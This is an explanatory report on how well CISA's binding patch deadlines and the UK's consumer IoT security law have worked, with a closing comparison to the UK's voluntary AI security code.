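For the most urgent flaws, an agency has three days to make the repair and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA made the change partly because AI may give defenders less time between the release of an update and the first attack.

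CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for an upgrade (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Such short deadlines are already in use. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported one for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use (*CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

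Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so the available studies all concern the old ones. Some private firms, for which the list was only advice, will also have to comply if they want to sell cloud services to the federal government. FedRAMP, the programme that approves these services, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date (FedRAMP (2026)).

### Agencies repaired more flaws on time

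The most detailed comparison comes from Bitsight, which sells security ratings and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses Bitsight's scans of 1.4 million organisations during 2023. Bitsight could recognise 7,772 flaws over the internet without breaking in, and 195 of them were on the list. It recorded when it first and last saw each flaw at each organisation, and estimated repair times from those dates.

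Federal agencies repaired 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, an absolute difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies repaired 54% in time and the others 34%. The order seems to have helped, but agencies still missed nearly half of these one-week deadlines.

An outside scan can't see machines hidden from the internet, and a switched-off server looks much like a repaired one. Bitsight also began detecting some flaws only after their deadlines had passed. It recorded no on-time repairs of one flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software because it began looking for that flaw in September 2023, when only neglected servers still had it. Late detection makes both groups look slower than they were, but it doesn't obviously favour the agencies.

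The bigger problem is that agencies differ from most other organisations in ways besides being subject to the order. They tend to be large, and Bitsight found that organisations with more employees repaired listed flaws faster. Edwards does not describe adjusting for size when comparing agencies with other organisations. Agencies also have a government dashboard that shows which listed flaws they still have, so some of the 15 points may come from staff and tools rather than the order.

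CISA's own figures help with this problem because they follow two groups over time. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley) reports on the share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more. By 2023, this share had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service but were not under orders.

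This comparison is better than Bitsight's in one respect, because both groups received CISA's scan results. If agencies would have improved by 31% without the order, the order reduced the remaining share of long-open flaws by a further 59%. However, CISA was judging its own programme, and it gave only the percentage falls, without the starting shares. If 20% of the agencies' flaws and 50% of the other group's were long-open at the start, the agencies' share would have fallen by about 14 percentage points and the other group's by about 16, and the order would look much less effective.

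Independent auditors have also found agencies well behind. TIGTA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated* (2023) examined the IRS, the tax agency. Between September and December 2022, the IRS had from 494 to 5,976 listed flaws past their deadline and failed to track another 14, MeriTalk reported. It also wasn't isolating or removing all the affected machines, though the order required it to. DOI OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025) found that the Interior Department had still not dealt with some known flaws, despite federal policy. Two agencies can't represent the whole government, but these audits are a reason not to assume that agencies have fixed flaws just because they were ordered to.

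The new deadlines allow a better test. From 7 December, agencies have three days to repair some flaws that used to have a deadline of two or three weeks, while the deadlines remain optional for most private firms. CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions for every flaw, so firms know almost as much as agencies do about which ones are urgent. If agencies start repairing those flaws much faster and firms of similar size don't, the shorter deadline is the likely reason. Researchers would have to exclude the cloud companies that FedRAMP now binds from the comparison.

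### Listed flaws attract attention anyway

Bitsight also found that organisations took a median of about 175 days to repair listed flaws and 621 days to repair unlisted ones. This difference could mean that the list works very well as advice, since nearly all of these organisations were free to ignore it.

But the listed flaws were also more dangerous. Nearly 60% of them were rated "critical", the highest severity, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. Listing made almost no difference to repair times for medium-severity flaws. Organisations repaired listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast.

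Even these smaller differences probably overstate the effect of the list. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and software makers, security companies and the press also warn about the same attacks. Bitsight found that organisations repaired listed flaws about 2.5 times as fast if criminals had used them for ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). CISA did not label which flaws had been used this way until October 2023, so for most of the year studied, organisations must have had other reasons to hurry.

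### Repair slowed in 2025

More recent figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, and from Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the report. The first three rows below count each affected machine separately and come from Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The last two rows are Verizon's figures for complete repair, as CyberScoop reported them.

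| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of listed flaws on machines | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Repaired before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Listed flaws that organisations repaired completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to complete repair | 32 days | 43 days |

The share of listed flaws that organisations left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%, according to Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*.

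The percentages from Qualys imply that organisations closed about 343 million cases within 28 days of listing in 2025, up from 216 million, but the total number of cases grew faster, by 78%. Abbasi concludes that firms need automated repair. That conclusion serves Qualys's commercial interest, but the growth in workload plausibly explains the slowdown. Neither more advice nor a stricter order gives security teams more time, so CISA's new directive lets agencies put off the less dangerous repairs.

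These figures do not separate federal agencies from other organisations, so they can't show whether the order protected agencies from the slowdown.

### Telling owners directly

With a public list, each organisation has to work out for itself whether it has the flaw. A more direct method is to message the owners of vulnerable machines. Researchers have tested this method in controlled experiments, and the same kind of experiment could have tested the OpenClaw warnings.

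In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014) tested whether emailing the owners of vulnerable machines made them more likely to fix the problem. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Three weeks after it became public, the researchers found about 150,000 machines that still had it. They emailed a random half of the owners first and the other half just over a week later. When the second emails went out, 39.5% of the first group had repaired the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second.

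The owners were divided at random, so the email itself caused the difference of nearly 13 percentage points. A personal message helped even though Heartbleed had been in the news around the world. But six in ten of the owners who received one had not repaired the flaw by then.

Later experiments had weaker results. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) studied 44,000 vulnerable websites and found that notification raised the repair rate only slightly. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still open to attack. The main difficulty was reaching anyone. Only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports sent were read, although about 40% of those readers then had the problem fixed.

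*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of notifying the owners of vulnerable systems. Detailed messages sent straight to a network's listed contact worked better than messages passed on by national response teams. Most owners still did nothing, and a second message did not help.

These experiments suggest that federal agencies have an advantage partly because they are easy to reach. CISA scans their systems and can alert them within 24 hours of finding a listed flaw, and the new directive requires them to confirm their internet addresses every quarter (CISA (2026)). A government could offer private firms the same scans and alerts without ordering them to repair anything. CISA already does this for organisations that sign up, and the alerts may explain part of the 31% improvement in that group.

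### A listed flaw in AI software

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents and other applications by connecting blocks on a screen. In 2025, researchers found that anyone who could reach a Langflow server could run their own code on it without logging in. An intruder could then read anything on the server, often including the digital keys to paid AI models and company databases.

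On 31 March 2025, Langflow's developers released a version that fixed the flaw CVE-2025-3248. CISA added the flaw to its list more than a month later, on 5 May, and gave agencies until 26 May to repair it. Users who had updated promptly were already protected. In June, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using the flaw to install malware called Flodrix. Flodrix makes a server take part in attacks on other people's websites, so much of the harm falls on people other than the server's owner.

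There appears to be no published count of how many Langflow servers still had the flaw before the listing, at the deadline and afterwards. Censys could see 466 Langflow servers in early May 2025, including any that their owners had already updated. If its records include version numbers, Censys could work out how quickly owners updated before and after the listing on 5 May. But probably too few of the 466 belong to federal agencies to tell whether the order made a difference. Testing that would require a listed flaw in AI software that both agencies and firms use widely.

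## The UK's rules for connected devices: from voluntary code to law

CISA's deadlines are mandatory for federal agencies but only advice for everyone else. The UK started with advice, publishing a voluntary code in 2018 for makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and televisions, and made parts of that code law in April 2024. Researchers found that the share of manufacturers giving the public a way to report security flaws rose from 10% in 2018 to 41% in 2025, and the law probably explains much of the rise since 2023. This evidence is about connected devices rather than AI.

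### Three requirements out of thirteen

In October 2016, attackers used malware called Mirai to take over insecure devices and flood other people's systems with traffic. The UK government began a review that December and published its final code, with 13 guidelines, in October 2018. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code in February 2019 and turned it into a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. A 2022 act created the legal powers for *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023*, which took effect on 29 April 2024.

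The law turns parts of three guidelines into duties, which DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) summarises:

- Passwords must be unique and hard to guess, so a maker can't ship every camera with the password "admin".
- The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and say when the person reporting one will get an acknowledgement and updates.
- The manufacturer must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

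The third requirement is more about honesty than security, because the manufacturer chooses how long to provide security updates. Manufacturers declare their own compliance in a statement that accompanies the product. Importers and shops have duties too. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues.

### Why the government gave up on voluntary uptake

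The government proposed a law in May 2019, less than seven months after publishing the final code. The *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (2019), from DCMS, the department then in charge, said many products still had "significant shortcomings". When the government decided to go ahead, DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) cited a review of 331 manufacturers, more than 90% of which lacked an adequate system for handling reports of flaws.

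That review dated from 2018, the year the code came out, so it was weak evidence that the code had failed. Later evidence was stronger. In 2020, four in five manufacturers still had no public channel for reporting flaws, and in April 2021 a minister told Parliament that poor practices "remain commonplace" (UK Parliament's *Regulating Consumer Connected Product Cyber Security* (2021)).

Shoppers gave manufacturers little reason to improve security. In a government survey of 6,482 consumers, 72% of those who did not rank security among their top four considerations said they assumed devices already had it. Makers of devices for businesses, whose customers are more likely to ask about security, did much better. Of 48 such makers that researchers track separately, 42 had a way for people to report security flaws in 2023, although the law had not yet taken effect and is aimed mainly at consumer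 devices.

The government chose its three requirements partly because they are easy to test. DCMS wrote that products "either meet these requirements or they do not". It also feared that making all 13 guidelines compulsory would burden small firms. Some respondents to the consultation wanted more requirements, and one warned of a race to the bottom in which firms did only the three things required by law. The government promised to add requirements in stages, but does not appear to have added any yet.

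### The yearly counts

Copper Horse, a British security company, does the counts for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. ("IoT", or Internet of Things, means connected devices.) Copper Horse's researchers list the best-selling connected products at large retailers worldwide, then search each manufacturer's website for a policy on reporting flaws. The latest count is in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026).

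The last column of the table shows how many manufacturers also say when they will respond, as UK law now requires.

| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Policy that also gives response times |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% (64 of 338) | 4 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% (90 of 332) | 34 |
| 2023 | 24.0% (107 of 446) | 42 |
| 2024 | 35.6% (163 of 458) | 97 |
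| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) | 136 |

This is good evidence of what manufacturers do, because anyone can check whether a policy is online. But it covers only one of the three requirements, and it isn't a compliance rate. The IoT Security Foundation (2023) announced that 76% of manufacturers did not comply with the coming law, although its sample is worldwide and some of those companies may sell nothing in the UK.

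The result also depends heavily on which companies the researchers include. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?*, an American survey of 75 makers of popular devices, found that only 28% lacked an easy-to-find way to report a flaw.

### Did the law cause the rise?

The share fell in 2023 because the sample changed. That year's edition of the count added 121 manufacturers, of which only six had a policy (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023). Without these additions, the share would have risen to 31%.

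Changes in the sample can't fully explain the rise from 24% to 36% in 2024. Even if all 34 companies that joined that year had a policy and none of the 22 entries that left did, the share would have reached only 31%. Probably far fewer of the newcomers had one, since only 16 of the 68 companies that joined a year later did. In 2025, turnover in the sample could have added at most one percentage point to a rise of five, and the rest came from manufacturers that changed their practices.

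They might have done so without the law, because adoption in the original sample was already growing by about four percentage points a year between 2018 and 2023. Neve and Rogers (2024), in the next edition, point out that the 2024 figure is close to where that trend would have led. However, the trend comes from the original companies, and the 2024 figure comes from a wider group that had started much lower. Adoption in the wider group rose by almost 12 points in a year.

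The response times are stronger evidence. In 2020, only four of the 64 manufacturers with a policy included response times, so firms that adopted policies for their own reasons rarely gave them. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of manufacturers with a policy that included response times rose by 55, while the number with a policy without them rose by one. Almost all of the net increase in the year the UK requirement took effect therefore came from policies that met both parts of it.

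Some companies also mentioned the law when they made changes. Casio had no way to report flaws in 2023, but a year later it had a page for this with the law's initials in the title. Hoover stopped new customers from enrolling in one of its apps on the day the law took effect, and gave the law as its reason. In 2025, Panesar and colleagues found new policies in the legal sections of company websites, where researchers trying to report a flaw might not look.

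Announcing the law seems to have had less effect. The government proposed it in 2019 and confirmed its plans in 2021, but the share of firms with a policy kept growing at much the same pace until 2023. However, the number of firms that gave response times rose from four to 34 between 2020 and 2022, so some may have prepared early or followed the new European standard. It is impossible to separate the effect of the law from that of its final deadline, which firms had known about since at least September 2023.

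Rules elsewhere are a weaker explanation for 2024, though they may matter more for 2025. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers to have such policies, doesn't apply in full until December 2027. Australia's matching rule began in March 2026, after the latest count, and the American labelling scheme announced in 2024 is voluntary.

Comparing shops in different places could help to separate these causes. The researchers checked which makers of popular devices had a policy at a few large retailers:

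| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| EU | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US | 38% | 45% | 78% |

The UK moved ahead of the other regions in the year the law took effect. Part of its lead comes from three retailers that the researchers added in 2024, but the share also rose from 56% to 69% at the three retailers they had checked before. The other regions then caught up, which might mean the law made only a temporary difference.

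A better explanation is that many manufacturers sell the same products everywhere, and a policy written for British customers is online for Americans too. Another is that the researchers changed their method in 2025, when they began to count no more than 15 manufacturers at each foreign retailer. Walmart's share rose from 8 of 29 to 11 of 15, and some of that rise may have come from dropping less popular brands from the count.

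The law is therefore the most likely main cause of the jump in 2024, though its exact contribution is unknown. Copper Horse publishes its data, so a researcher could follow the original companies through 2025 and compare those that sell in the UK with those that don't.

### A policy does not mean that anyone answers

Some of the new policies were of little use. Casio had set the wrong permissions on its reporting form, so outsiders couldn't open it. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. The exercise company Peloton met the recommended response times for only 11% of reports, according to the platform that handles them.

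Manufacturers' own statements are less reliable still. Just before the law took effect, researchers working for DSIT surveyed 33 manufacturers, and 58% said they had a public contact for all their products. When the researchers checked the public information of 70 companies, they found evidence of a contact for only 24. The survey reached fewer than one in ten of the manufacturers on the researchers' list, and some declined to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply.

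The counts also do not show whether attackers now take over fewer devices. Finding out would require figures on hijacked devices from before and after April 2024, separated by when the maker sold each device, because older devices stay in people's homes for years.

### No published penalties so far

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. It can order a company to comply, stop sales or recall products, and it can fine the company or ask a court to let it seize the goods, according to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations*.

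There is no sign that OPSS has used these powers publicly. Its lists of enforcement actions for April to September 2024 and April to September 2025 have no heading for device security. The list for October 2025 to March 2026 covers toys, soap, doors and an Ethernet cable that had failed a fire test. OPSS may have settled cases privately, and it sometimes adds actions to its lists later.

If the law caused the rise in 2024, it did so without a well-known fine. Large manufacturers may comply because their lawyers tell them to, or because shops ask for the statement of compliance. In 2025, all the popular devices sold by Currys, John Lewis and Argos, the three British retailers with the best results, came from manufacturers with a policy, compared with 60% at Amazon UK.

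Obscure sellers have less to fear. The researchers found a vehicle GPS tracker with no brand name on Walmart's American website. A regulator can't fine a manufacturer it can't identify, so it would have to act against the importer or the shop. In December 2025, OPSS began an awareness campaign about safety issues with connected products (Business Companion's *My safety* (2025)), but shoppers can't easily identify the maker of an unbranded tracker either.

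The regulations require the government to review them and publish its first report within five years, by late April 2029. DSIT's study ended in the month the law took effect, so it provides a baseline but can't show what the law achieved.

### How far AI security has followed the same route

| Step | Connected devices | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Final UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
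| European Standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| UK law in force | April 2024 | None |

The UK's AI security code closely resembles its code for connected devices, as techUK noted in 2024. Both have 13 main points, and the government took both to ETSI. If AI security followed the same timetable, a law would take effect in summer 2030.

But the AI code would be harder to turn into law than the device code. A tester can buy a camera and check in minutes whether it has a shared default password, and a manufacturer can remove that weakness completely. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, so a law can't simply ban AI systems that are vulnerable to it. It could require developers to limit the damage, but an inspector would have to judge whether the limits were strict enough.

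Some of the AI standard's requirements, such as publishing a policy for reporting flaws, would be as easy to check as a password. A law could begin with these, as the device law began with three simple duties. But such a law would achieve less, because a published policy does little to stop someone from stealing model weights, whereas weak passwords are one of the two main ways attackers get into connected devices.

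AI is also harder to control at the point of sale. Most devices pass through an importer and a shop, and the law makes both responsible, but a user can download a program such as Ollama directly and free of charge.

### The case for a voluntary stage

The best argument for starting with a voluntary code is that it lets governments test requirements before they bind anyone. A bad recommendation is easy to correct before it becomes a law that could force thousands of firms to spend money on the wrong thing. In 2019, for example, the UK government wanted to make shops sell only devices with a security label. Respondents to its consultation objected that a printed label can't keep up with newly discovered flaws, and the final law requires a statement of compliance instead.

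The voluntary years also gave other countries time to adopt the same measures. Australia and India based codes on the British one, and Singapore and Finland drew on it for their labels. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) gave the existence of internationally accepted standards as a reason to start enforcing them. Shared standards let a manufacturer that sells in many countries meet one set of requirements instead of several. By the time the law arrived, manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that most of its requirements were straightforward and that they liked the decision to phase them in.

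A voluntary stage doesn't reveal or resolve problems that matter only once a rule is binding. After the UK's voluntary code, manufacturers still didn't know whether the law covered certain Bluetooth products, and they feared having to scrap stock already in warehouses.

The case for trying out requirements in a voluntary code before making them law is stronger for AI than it was for passwords, because both the attacks and the defences are changing quickly. But a trial needs results, and nobody appears to be counting the developers that follow the AI code. For connected devices, the counts began in the year the code was published, so the government could see how slowly manufacturers were acting.

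Waiting to legislate also leaves insecure devices in use. Manufacturers could go on selling cameras with a shared default password for five and a half years after the UK published its device code, and the law does nothing to fix the ones people already own.
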